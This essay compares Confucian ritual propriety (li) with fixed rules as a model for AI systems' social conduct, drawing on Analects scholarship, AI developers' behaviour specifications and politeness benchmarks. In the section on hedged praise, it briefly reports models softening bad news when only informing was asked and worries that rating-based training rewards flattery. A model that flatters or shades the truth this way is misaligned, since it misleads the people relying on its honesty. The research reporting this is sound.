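# Ritual propriety (li) as a model for how AI systems handle social norms

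## What ritual propriety is in the early Confucian texts

In Confucian thought, li, usually translated as "ritual" or "ritual propriety", means the learned forms of conduct, from funerals to greetings, that people use to express respect. The right form depends on a person's role, their relationship to the others involved and the occasion. Confucius (551–479 BCE) made his reputation as an expert in these forms, and his followers built much of their ethics around them.

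A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to converse and carry out tasks. It needs manners because it greets people, turns down requests, apologises for errors and drafts letters of condolence. Those manners could come from fixed rules or from something like li. A fixed rule is an instruction stated in advance that applies the same way whenever its conditions are met, such as "address every user by first name". Such a rule is easy to check, but it gives the same result for a teenager asking about homework and a widow asking how to close her husband's bank account, which would be different occasions under li. Li has rules too. Sarkissian (2014), in *Ritual and Rightness in the Analects*, calls it a set of rules and protocols, and some of the protocols were minute. Fixed rules and li differ in how someone learns the norms and how far the norms can be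 adapted to each case.

### The range of li

The word li was originally religious, and its written character combines a vessel full of offerings with an altar stand. According to Sarkissian, its root meaning covers formal rites such as funerals, banquets and the offering of a sheep at the start of the month. Confucius and his circle belonged to the ru, a class of experts who carried out ceremonies for courts and clans. Their idea of li broadened as their interests widened to social and political reform. In the Analects, the collection of sayings and scenes through which later readers know Confucius, li includes ancestor worship, the burial of parents, court protocol, and customs of respectful behaviour among family, friends and neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* quotes the philosopher Amy Olberding's explanation for this breadth, which is that the Confucians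 did not distinguish good manners from political civility, since both consist in reading a situation and acting to communicate respect.

Book 10 of the Analects consists almost entirely of conduct of this kind. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, an annotated translation, reads the book as a portrait of the highly ritualised life that the Confucian school prescribed. In his own neighbourhood Confucius was warm and seemed to find it difficult to speak, while at court and in the ancestral temples he was articulate, though cautious. He was familiar with lower-ranking officials and respectful with higher-ranking ones. When he saw someone in mourning clothes, he changed his expression, however well he knew the person, and if he was riding in his carriage, he bowed against the carriage bar. He did not bow when a friend sent him a gift, even a horse or carriage, unless it was sacrificial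 meat. Eno takes the missing bow as a sign of intimacy, so omitting it was the correct conduct between friends.

When Confucius was ill in bed and his ruler came to visit, he lay with his head to the east, his court robes over him and his sash laid across them. Tiwald (2026), in *Episode 37 of “This Is the Way”*, a podcast on Chinese philosophy, lists this as a case of Confucius adjusting protocol to accommodate illness. Confucius could not stand up to put on court dress, as a strict rule would require, but he kept as much of the form as his condition allowed, and his ruler could still see the respect in it.

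Early Confucian ritual texts list some of the items in book 10 of the Analects as rules, as Eno notes. He suspects that the passage on dress, which forbids wearing a lambskin jacket or a black cap on a condolence call, may be a piece of ritual code that was added to the book's portrait of Confucius. Book 10 also shows a person carrying out the rules, whom students could picture and copy. The podcast's guest, the scholar Mark Csikszentmihalyi, goes further in a 2026 book that portrays Confucius as a "ritual prodigy", and the podcast discusses whether such wisdom can be innate. Everyone else has to study li, and in Analects 16.13 Confucius tells his own son that a person who has not learned it has nothing to stand on.

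### Ren, yi, jing and junzi

Four other terms turn up wherever the early texts discuss li.

Ren (humaneness) is the chief Confucian virtue. Before Confucius, the word meant something like the strong and handsome appearance of an aristocrat, but in the Analects it is a moral excellence that anyone can reach. It can refer either to one virtue among several, which Analects 12.22 explains as caring for others, or to goodness as a whole. Eno remarks that the disciples keep pressing Confucius to define ren and he keeps avoiding a definition.

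Yi (rightness) is what is fitting or right in a situation, and also the disposition to do it. The word's earliest uses concern a fitting appearance, and its moral sense came later. In Sarkissian's account, yi guides people where they do not know the relevant form of li, where more than one seems to apply, or where none exists.

Jing (reverence) is the serious, respectful attention that people are supposed to bring to a ritual. Eno traces it to a notion of alertness, which combined a subordinate's attention to a task with the respect for superiors that this attention shows. In Analects 3.26 Confucius dismisses people who perform li without jing.

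The word "junzi" originally meant a ruler's son. The Confucians used it for an ethically cultivated person whom others take as a model, and it is now often translated as "exemplary person." Such a person is devoted to the traditional forms and can also judge what is right in a given situation. This judgment matters as much as the devotion, since someone who had only the forms would not know what to do in situations they don't cover.

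### The texts and their dates

The Analects contains about five hundred short passages in twenty books. Chinese tradition held that the disciples compiled it soon after Confucius died in 479 BCE. Eno writes that modern scholars generally think it took shape over two to three centuries and that little if any of it reliably records Confucius's own words. *Confucius and His Disciples in the Lunyu* (Goldin 2018) reports an emerging consensus that the text as we have it did not exist before the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE). Particular sayings can be much older than the book. A different version of Analects 12.1, one of the most important passages for li, appears in a bamboo manuscript from about 300 BCE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Confucius calls his philosophy "historically underdetermined", meaning that the early sources support more than one coherent set of doctrines.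 "Confucius says" therefore means here that the Analects attributes the words to him.

The Mencius records the teaching of Mencius, who lived in the 4th century BCE. The Xunzi records the thought of Xunzi, who lived in the 4th and 3rd centuries BCE, and includes an influential account of how ritual began. The Book of Rites (Liji) describes the ceremonies, social forms and administration of the Zhou dynasty, whose early centuries Confucius admired. Its texts date from the Warring States period (about the 5th to the 3rd century BCE) and the early Han, and the court scholar Dai Sheng gave the collection roughly its present form in the 1st century BCE.

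In later Chinese philosophy, Neo-Confucians such as Zhu Xi (1130–1200 CE) emphasized a different li, which means "principle", the pattern or order in things. The two words sound alike and are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, but they have different Chinese characters: 禮 for ritual and 理 for principle. This report is only about the first.

### How li relates to ren

The Analects never settles how ritual forms relate to the virtue. The philosopher Kwong-loi Shun classified the possible answers in a 1993 article, and most later discussion uses his terms. *Li as Cultural Grammar* (Li 2007) sets out the passages that support each side.

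On the instrumental reading, ren is a condition we can understand without mentioning li, and li is a means of cultivating and expressing it. The main evidence is Analects 3.3: "If a man is not ren, what can he do with li?" The question makes little sense if ren is just the observance of li. Confucius also accepts some changes to li, as when he goes along with a cheaper ceremonial cap (9.3), but he never suggests revising ren.

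The definitional reading identifies ren with general observance of the li that existed in Confucius's society. Its evidence is Analects 12.1, where his favourite disciple, Yan Hui, asks about ren and Confucius answers, "Conquer yourself and return to li: that is ren." Asked for details, Confucius tells him not to look at, listen to, say or do anything that is not li. This reading also helps explain Confucius's conservatism. When the disciple Zigong wants to stop offering a lamb at the monthly ceremony, Confucius replies that Zigong cares about the lamb, while he himself cares about the li (3.17).

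The conflict has several possible explanations. Confucius fitted his advice to the student, and in 11.22 he gives two disciples opposite answers to the same question, so 12.1 may be advice for Yan Hui rather than a definition. The passages may also come from different hands. Bruce and Taeko Brooks think the parts that put ren first come from Confucius and his immediate disciples, and the parts that elevate ritual come from a later faction led by his descendants. Eno doubts that anyone can date the layers so precisely, though he too thinks book 12 is probably late. A third explanation is that the verb wei in 12.1, which many translators render as "constitutes", may instead mean "results in". Li points to another Analects passage (17.23) where only the second meaning works, because a brave man without yi can cause disorder but cannot be disorder. When the historian Sima Qian quoted that line,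 he replaced wei with an unambiguous word for "results in".

Shun's own solution compares the relation between li and ren to the relation between a wedding ceremony and marriage. Within a given community, going through certain motions on the proper occasion is getting married; the motions do not cause the marriage as a separate event. Other communities use quite different motions, so no particular set defines marriage. Similarly, on this view, people need some shared set of forms to express respect and make it intelligible, but the forms may differ between communities and change piecemeal over time.

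Chenyang Li objects that the wedding analogy ties ren too closely to li. A couple who complete the ceremony are necessarily married, but Confucius clearly thinks that a person can go through the forms of li and still lack ren. Li therefore compares li to grammar and ren to the mastery of a language. Grammar is necessary for mastery but far from sufficient. Children learn it mostly by imitating adults, it changes slowly, and a master may break it on purpose. This comparison fits Analects 3.3 better than the wedding analogy does, but it depends on reading the verb in 12.1 as "results in", which is only one of two possible meanings.

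Zhang (2023), in *Why Observing Li Is Not the Instrument to Attain Ren*, rejects the assumption that practising li produces ren. Zhang argues that if a person needs li to become ren, and needs ren before any observance of li counts as genuine, nobody can begin. He concludes that li is only the outward expression of ren. He also cites Guan Zhong, a 7th-century BCE prime minister whom Confucius mocks for not knowing li (3.22) and yet, on Zhang's reading, credits with ren (14.17). The circularity is less serious than it looks, because ren need not be all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Chinese ethics takes 3.3 to imply a raw ren that practice then refines, and a beginner could start from that. The case of Guan Zhong is harder to answer, unless the two verdicts on him come from different authors, which is quite possible in a text like the Analects.

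The same entry concludes that observing li is only one part of ren and a means to some of its other parts. This seems to fit the passages best as a whole, although it may be a reconstruction that no single contributor to the Analects held. If ren were defined as observing li, an AI system that reliably observed a community's forms would have that community's highest virtue. That is hard to believe, and Analects 3.3 counts against it. Li's grammar allows the more modest claim that a system can be competent in the forms, and that people can test this competence without crediting the system with ren.

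### Where a language model's manners come from

A language model first learns manners from its training text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, including letters, novels, forum quarrels, customer-service exchanges and etiquette guides. To predict accurately, it has to pick up how people address a judge or a grieving friend. At this stage the model can produce many registers, including rude ones, but has no settled preference among them. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it usually behaves. Developers show it example replies, people or other AI systems rate its answers, and some developers also write principles for judging those answers. The model's polite, helpful manner comes largely from this stage. Finally, the company that deploys the model in a product adds instructions that accompany the user's messages, such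 as to keep replies short, use surnames and avoid jokes about bereavement. These instructions are often fixed rules. What the model learns from its training text is closer to how the child in Li's account learns grammar, through exposure to examples before anyone states a rule. The ratings resemble the constant correction by parents and older siblings that Sarkissian describes, except that the family lives with the child, while the raters will probably never meet the people the model talks to.

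## The case for learned propriety over fixed rules

If a model learns its manners from examples and correction, much as a child does, li may describe what its developers are aiming for better than a list of instructions would. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. What counts as respectful varies with role, relation, occasion and manner, in more combinations than a rulebook can list.
2. People learn to handle this variety from exemplars, practice and correction.
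3. The manner of an act carries moral content, so a failure of manner can be a moral failure.
4. A trained language model can learn manners in a comparable way.
5. Therefore li describes the aim for a model's social conduct better than fixed rules do.

Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, defends a similar argument. Seok would complement or replace programmed moral rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, with a system that learns the duties of particular roles and relationships. Developers have tended to picture an ethical machine as a set of such rules, but the rules can conflict with each other and they fail in exceptional situations.

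### Three condolence messages

Suppose a user asks a model to write to someone whose mother has died. A developer could write a rule that such messages must express sympathy, mention the person who died, offer help, and stay under sixty words. The rule might produce "I was so sorry to hear that your mother has died. Please let me know if there is anything I can do." Nothing in this message is wrong, but a considerate person would probably write differently to different people.

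- To a friend: "Oh, Dan. I'm so sorry about your mum. I keep thinking of her shouting at the football. I'll bring dinner round on Thursday, and you don't have to talk."
- To a superior at work: "Dear Dr Osei, I was very sorry to hear of your mother's death, and I send my sympathy to you and your family. We have covered your meetings until the end of the month. Please don't feel you need to reply."
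- To a stranger: "Dear Ms Brandt, we haven't met. Your mother taught me chemistry thirty years ago, and she is the reason I became a nurse. I was sorry to read that she had died."

Dr Osei might find the first message presumptuous, and Dan would read the second as a sign that something had gone wrong between them. Ms Brandt needs to know who is writing before the sympathy makes sense. The dinner and the covered meetings are both offers of help, each in a form the relationship allows. Only the user can supply the details about the football and the chemistry lessons, so the model has to ask for them before drafting.

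Replacing the one rule with three, as a defender of rules might suggest, would still miss relevant details. The superior may also be an old friend, Dan may not have spoken to his mother for years, and the stranger may be the driver of the other car. Ten kinds of relationship, ten occasions, five degrees of closeness and four media already make 2,000 combinations.

Even if a general rule such as "match the tone to the relationship" covered every case, only someone who already knows which tone matches which relationship could follow it. The rule relies on the skill it was supposed to replace. This is a better reason to think fixed rules are not enough than the number of cases, since a computer can easily store 2,000 rules. Chenyang Li's comparison of li to grammar even seems to suggest that fixed rules could be enough, because a grammar covers an unlimited number of sentences with a limited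 number of rules.

The skill of judging what is appropriate is also local. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, stays with a college friend. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge, but it never occurs to her to read the journals on the guest-room shelf. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where she also has an old friend, she would not have known whether an unexpected call was welcome or even polite.

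### How people learn manners

Two- and three-year-olds can infer that a norm exists after seeing it in action once, and they object when someone else breaks it, according to research that Leibo and colleagues review. Adults follow most norms, such as lowering their voices indoors, without thinking about them. Some of these norms can't be put in a rulebook. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule, as they do in proverbs and laws, and implicit if the community has no standard way of putting it into words. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

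People also learn manners from rules. Parents tell children to say thank you, and Confucius told his son to study li. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong compares the process to tennis, where a player has to know the rules and techniques and then practise the strokes. The premise that people learn manners through practice is therefore truer of fluency than of the first lessons, and it gives no reason to keep rules out of a model's training.

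### Why manner matters

In Analects 2.7, Confucius complains that people now call it filial just to feed one's parents. He says people feed their dogs and horses too, so without respect there is no difference. In 2.8, he adds that taking over the work and serving elders first is not enough, because the difficult part is the demeanour. Confucius thinks the children in both passages have failed their parents, even though they give them what they need.

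Wong, in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, connects these passages with Joel Kupperman's complaint that mainstream analytic philosophy practises "big moment ethics". This approach concentrates on rare, high-stakes decisions and strips away most of the detail, as in the trolley problem, where someone must choose whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Kupperman thought that the verdicts often fail to carry over once the detail is restored, and that the approach turns the rest of life into an "ethical free-play zone" where people may do as they like. He wanted ethics to cover a person's style of dealing with others, and he borrowed from the Confucians an ideal of naturalness, in which people are comfortable with their behaviour and it fits what they are normally like. A child who mumbles "thank you" after a reminder, for example, has said the right words without conveying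 thanks.

Kupperman's complaint matters for language models because many of their conversations contain no big moment. A model could pass every test on dangerous requests and still be curt with a thousand worried people a day.

Wong finds three functions of li in the literature. The communicative function is the one that Chenyang Li's grammar describes, in which the forms are a public medium that lets members of a community recognise each other's respect and care. Wong illustrates it with an argument by Kelly Epley. Someone from a community where people ask for help outright may fail to help a person from a community where they don't, even when the need is plain, because no request came. Similarly, the condolence "Let me know if there is anything I can do" offers almost nothing where people do not ask for help.

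The formative function of li is its effect on the person who performs it. Xunzi thought people are inclined to be selfish, and that ritual trims their excessive desires and strengthens feelings that are too weak. With practice, the right response becomes spontaneous. Li also has an aesthetic function. Graceful conduct is pleasant to be around, which reduces friction, and it shows a person's regard for others.

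The communicative function carries over most easily to a language model, since the user can understand the forms regardless of what produced them. The aesthetic function survives in wording, length and pace. The formative function fits badly because a model usually has the same parameters after a conversation as before it, whereas a person who writes many letters of condolence may get better at sympathy. A model's shaping has to happen in training. Li might also shape the user, but a user who has a model write every such letter loses the practice.

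### What a model can learn

In 2016 a group of AI safety researchers described a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. The task looked hard because designers expected to have to specify the common sense behind it. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned from its training text which of the two is likely to belong to someone. The politeness tests described in the next section measure how much a model has learned about manners from such text.

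A person can know the forms of propriety without being disposed to use them. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that machine ethics should aim at stable dispositions. Rule-based methods need someone to encode the principles in advance, and they become brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, training normally maximises the expected reward, E[R]. They also describe an earlier method that maximises E[R] − λL instead. L is the mean squared difference between the agent's probabilities of choosing each action and those of a template that behaves virtuously, and λ is the weight given to that difference. In a role-playing environment inspired by the border-inspection game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose.

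That result shows that training can instil a tendency without a hard rule. But the agent acted alone in a very simple world, and somebody had to write the template, which would be the hard part for manners. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that agents could also learn from imperfect examples, such as human demonstrations, and then refine what they learned through interaction. This is close to the Confucian view of learning, though they offer it as a research agenda.

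In *AIT Academy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a curriculum for AI agents on the Six Arts of classical Chinese education. They interpret ritual, one of the six, as "norm-aware participation". They train agents in this with a game in which nine agents try to work out each other's hidden motives, and they report a gain of 7 percentage points in social reasoning. Working out others' motives is useful for courtesy, but a suspicious and rude agent could also be good at it.

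Seok raised a different difficulty in 2024, observing that AI systems dealt with their users generically and anonymously, without recognising any particular relationship to them. This is less true now that models can draw on memories of earlier conversations. A model that remembers a user's bereavement can avoid a tactless joke a month later. But the people who rated its replies in training were strangers to that user, so the premise holds for competence in ritual forms but is weaker for learning within a relationship.

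### Li and the theory of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, discuss many of the same ideas in the vocabulary of social science. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. In their account, a behaviour is a norm when a large group of strangers shares a conventional pattern of sanctioning that encourages the behaviour or discourages the alternative.

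They want their theory to explain five features of appropriate behaviour:

- **Context dependence.** The same act can be right or wrong depending on the situation, the people's roles and the culture. One language model could run both a comedy-writing app and a technical support app, and a joke that suits the first would be out of place in the second.
- **Arbitrariness.** The group could have settled on something else. People may still care intensely: religious dissenters once accepted persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three.
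- **Automaticity.** People usually act appropriately without effort or deliberation.
- **Dynamism.** Norms can last for decades and then change fast. In one experiment a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25 per cent.
- **Sanctioning.** People uphold norms through approval, criticism and gossip.

Li depends on context, as norms do for Leibo and colleagues, and the naturalness Kupperman describes is close to their automaticity. Li goes further by giving the forms a purpose, to express respect, and by asking for reverence (jing) as well as compliance. It also covers conduct toward both intimates and strangers, whereas Leibo and colleagues reserve norms for dealings with strangers and explain conduct among friends by their shared history, such as whose turn it is to pay for dinner. For Confucius, li includes both bowing to a person in mourning and not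 bowing to a friend who sends a gift.

The difference also shows in how Leibo and colleagues model a decision. Following the political scientists March and Olsen, they have a language model answer three questions in turn: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Someone guided by li would also ask "what is this person to me?", and the letters to Dan and Dr Osei differ because the answer to that question differs.

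Li has less to offer on how norms work. Wong concedes that he has not shown why li should be the standard, especially for people who are not Confucians, or explained whether and when it can change. The second gap is serious for an ethics of technology, because new technology disrupts existing customs, and a standard that could hardly change would count against almost anything new. Leibo and colleagues can fill this gap fairly well with tipping points, changes in the law and deliberate collective action. They help less with what makes li binding. Precedent and sanctions explain why people comply, but Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that these can hold a harmful norm in place just as firmly, so judging whether anyone ought to comply requires yi (rightness).

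### Rules and judgement at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both combine rules with judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly favours cultivating good judgement over setting clear rules and decision procedures. It gives its model, Claude, factors to weigh and explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic compares this to the way people trust experienced senior professionals without giving them rigid checklists. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for things Claude should never do, one of which rules out meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026).

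OpenAI's Model Spec has a more legal structure. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives each policy and instruction a level of authority. When two of them conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. A small set of hard rules overrides everything else, and users and developers can override a larger set of defaults. Courtesy is mostly a default, so if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

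OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. The new version also has a default on social norms and drops most of the detailed rules about style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer.

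Replacing detailed style rules with a general instruction to follow social norms is a step towards li. Relying on users' preferences is a different idea, because li is a standard shared by a community. A user may want to send Dr Osei a flippant letter, but that preference doesn't account for how Dr Osei will take it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds that the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI removed kindness, curiosity and love of humanity as style guidance, because he does not consider them matters of style. Confucius would have agreed about kindness, but he would also have considered style important.

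### Objections

The early texts describe li in such minute detail that it looks like a rulebook. Wong quotes passages from book 10 of the Analects that specify a knee-length nightgown, an informal fur robe with a short right sleeve, and a mat that must be straight before Confucius will sit on it. When Confucius received a guest for his lord, he saluted the attendants to left and right with his robes in perfect order, and afterwards reported that the guest was no longer looking back. Wong replies that li depends so much on roles, relationships and circumstances that nobody can perform it well without some improvisation. This is convincing for receiving a guest, but less so for rules about details such as sleeve length. More accurately, li combines many fixed rules with the skill of recognising which one applies and how to adapt it, as Confucius did when he received his ruler in bed. The argument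 therefore supports the conclusion that fixed rules alone describe good manners badly.

Another objection is that virtue ethics already says all this. Aristotle's followers also hold that people acquire good character through practice, and Ghasemi and Crowley base their criticism of rules on virtue ethics, naming Confucian ren as only one of several traditions they would like to explore. Anthropic, too, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, partly because it expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Virtue ethics does share much of the case for learned dispositions. Kupperman's answer, which Wong reports, is that Aristotelian ethics has paid little attention to styles of interaction and treats ethical decisions as a one-person game. The condolence letters support him. A very kind person could still send Dan's letter to Dr Osei, because kindness does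 not include knowing which forms other people will recognise as kind.

The most practical objection to learned propriety is that fixed rules are easier to predict, audit and hold to under pressure. Anthropic accepts much of this. It says rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and gives that as a reason for its hard constraints. In ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, a commentator doubts that the constitution does much to keep Claude's outputs safe or even predictable, and suspects that wanting Claude to "understand and ideally agree" with its limits invites debate about them.

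Written rules do not guarantee obedience either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behaviour, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Still, researchers could measure the gaps in *SpecEval* only because the developers had written down what they wanted. An auditor who wants to know whether a condolence letter is fitting has to ask people who know the relevant customs, and they may disagree.

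The case for learned propriety over fixed rules depends on how much harm a mistake could do. One wrong answer about a pathogen could kill people, so a blunt rule that also blocks some harmless questions may be worth having. A greeting that is slightly too formal does little damage, and a rule that makes every greeting equally formal would get many of them wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a similar division, with a hard filter that enforces non-negotiable constraints before a more flexible policy chooses an action. Li describes what happens after the filter better than fixed rules do, though courtesy also needs a few firm rules, such as never making up a memory of the person who died in a condolence letter, whoever the letter is for.

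## How well language models handle ritual politeness

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models' politeness in several languages, mostly by giving them short social scenarios and scoring the replies. The results are evidence about whether models adjust their behavior to role, relationship and occasion, as li requires, or use one agreeable tone with everyone.

### Face and the two kinds of politeness

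Most of these researchers rely on a theory by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson that centers on face, the public self-image that everyone in a conversation wants to keep up. People want others to like and approve of them (positive face) and want to be free from demands and obstacles (negative face). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that many ordinary requests, criticisms and refusals threaten face by their nature. A criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face by taking up their time.

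Speakers soften such acts in two main ways. Positive politeness builds rapport, for example through compliments and expressions of interest. Negative politeness reduces the imposition through hedges and indirect wording. A speaker can also just hint, or speak "bald on record", without softening. The condolence letter to Dan mostly uses positive politeness, though "you don't have to talk" is negative politeness, as is "Please don't feel you need to reply" in the letter to Dr Osei.

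Brown and Levinson explain politeness by what people want for themselves. Li also includes forms of conduct that a person owes to a role or an occasion, such as Confucius's bow from his carriage to someone in mourning. Brown and Levinson's theory does, however, give researchers categories they can count.

### Hedged praise

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models the same task. In each scenario, someone has just done something, such as giving a presentation or playing the piano, and asks another person how it went. The scenario states what the second person really thinks, on a scale from zero to three hearts. It also states whether they want to be informative, kind or both, or leaves their aim open. Combining 13 settings, four ratings and four versions of the aim gives 208 scenarios.

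In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind about a poor performance often choose "It wasn't terrible", and the better models did too. The rank correlation with people's choices, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for a small Llama model. Even the better models sometimes softened bad news when the only aim was to inform.

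In the second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own replies. Evaluators preferred the model's reply to the human's in 66 per cent of trials. Zhao and Hawkins also paired replies written for the stated aim with replies written for a different one. Evaluators picked the reply written for the stated aim about 75 per cent of the time when models had written both, and 66 per cent when people had. The models must therefore have varied their polite tone to suit the aim.

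Zhao and Hawkins found the difference by sorting the replies by strategy, using two language models as annotators and correcting their labels by hand. People used more compliments and fewer hedges when the performance was better. The models also used more compliments, but they kept more negative politeness, such as hedging, than people did. A pianist who hears "I thought that was perhaps one of your stronger performances" may wonder what was wrong with it. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will mistake hedged praise for veiled criticism, although they did not test this.

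The evaluators' preference is weak evidence that the models handled politeness better. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators ignored the stated aim and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. If developers train models on ratings like these, they may also be rewarding flattery.

### Taarof and the taxi fare

Persian taarof is a harder test because a reply can sound polite and still be wrong. In this system of ritual politeness, people repeat offers, refuse them at first and play down compliments, and what they say often differs from what they mean.

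At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, for example, the driver says, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying: "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service." The driver's words don't mark the offer as ritual, so the passenger has to know what it means when a taxi driver in Iran makes it.

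Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. Each one gives the setting, the user's role, the model's role, context, an opening utterance and a written description of the expected response, which the model does not see. The researchers drew on 15 academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive should accept when an employee has brought everyone a traditional tea from home, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

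GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation, and agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people in three groups of 11 answered 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers are people whose Persian comes from their family background.

| Who replied | Correct where taarof is called for | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |
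| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as people who had never learned the custom. Their high scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because someone who took every offer at face value would also score well there. All the models did best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing at first. They did worst on making requests and answering compliments.

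Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness. It labelled 84.5 per cent of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. In the replies that fell short, Llama 3 had typically accepted an offer graciously without refusing it first, or made a courteous but direct request. This is the clearest evidence that a reply can be polite in tone without being proper.

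The models could handle taarof better than their English replies suggested. When the scenarios were translated into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o's rose by 33 points, and the other three models' scores rose by between 11 and 25 points. Yet deleting the mention of Iran from the English scenarios made little difference to the larger models' scores. Their answers seem to have depended much more on the language of the conversation than on where it was set.

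Some of the correct replies included bad reasons. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but gave the reason that the man customarily pays. Nobody had told the model that it was playing a man, and an Iranian friend should insist whether the other person is a man or a woman. In matched pairs of scenarios, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored about 13 points higher when the user was a woman.

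All five models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a retest on current models. Van Duijn and colleagues still use these scores as their main example of how models handle etiquette. They expect systems with memory and more knowledge of the user to adapt better, but note there is little evidence so far. The taarof scores show how models can fail at ritual politeness, but are probably a poor guide to how often they fail now.

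### Too much formality

*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 somewhat newer models on 1,719 questions about forms of address, kinship terms and social customs in Bangladesh. Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* is for peers and familiar people, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on forms of address, with 81 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on social customs such as hospitality and refusals, with 87 per cent. These are good scores, but most models chose overly polite pronouns far more often than insufficiently polite ones. The mistakes clustered in informal settings and where an elder speaks to a younger person. Sijan and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause, since most of the Bangla available to developers is formal.

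Excessive politeness is often harmless with a stranger, but an aunt who called her small nephew *apni*, the formal Bengali "you", would sound distant or sarcastic. Confucius did not bow when a friend sent him a horse, and a model that is deferential to everyone has missed part of li. The models also confused the kinship terms of different religious communities, usually by putting a Muslim term into a Hindu setting. This raises the question of whose custom a model should follow.

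The models hedged praise in English, took ritual offers literally in Persian and chose the formal pronoun in Bangla. In all three cases they acted as a courteous stranger might without knowing the people or the place, which suggests a common default.

Language models can change register to suit the situation. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, gave a small Japanese model pairs of scenarios that differed only in the social situation. In 93 per cent of the pairs, the model's preference between two honorific forms switched to suit the situation. Braun wrote the 56 items and tested only one model, so the result mainly shows that even a small model can learn to adjust honorifics in this way.

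Language models have more difficulty with polite forms that combine social signals. In everyday Persian, a speaker can show both respect and intimacy by departing from the usual grammar in two ways at once. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) found that GPT-4 used the first departure, which shows respect, but not the second, which adds intimacy. The model may not have learned the double form because it is rare.

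### False politeness and rude users

A person with good manners also notices when someone else's politeness is false. In mock politeness, a speaker uses polite words to say something impolite. For example, when a friend arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, someone might remark that such a busy man honors the place by coming.

Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, asked six models to label 100 short Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. Three fifths of the dialogues came from real sources, such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated. With only basic instructions, the models got 72 to 86 per cent right, and GPT-5.1 got 81. When the prompt included definitions and an example of each kind, the range narrowed to 83 to 88 per cent. Examples alone were less reliable, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 70 per cent.

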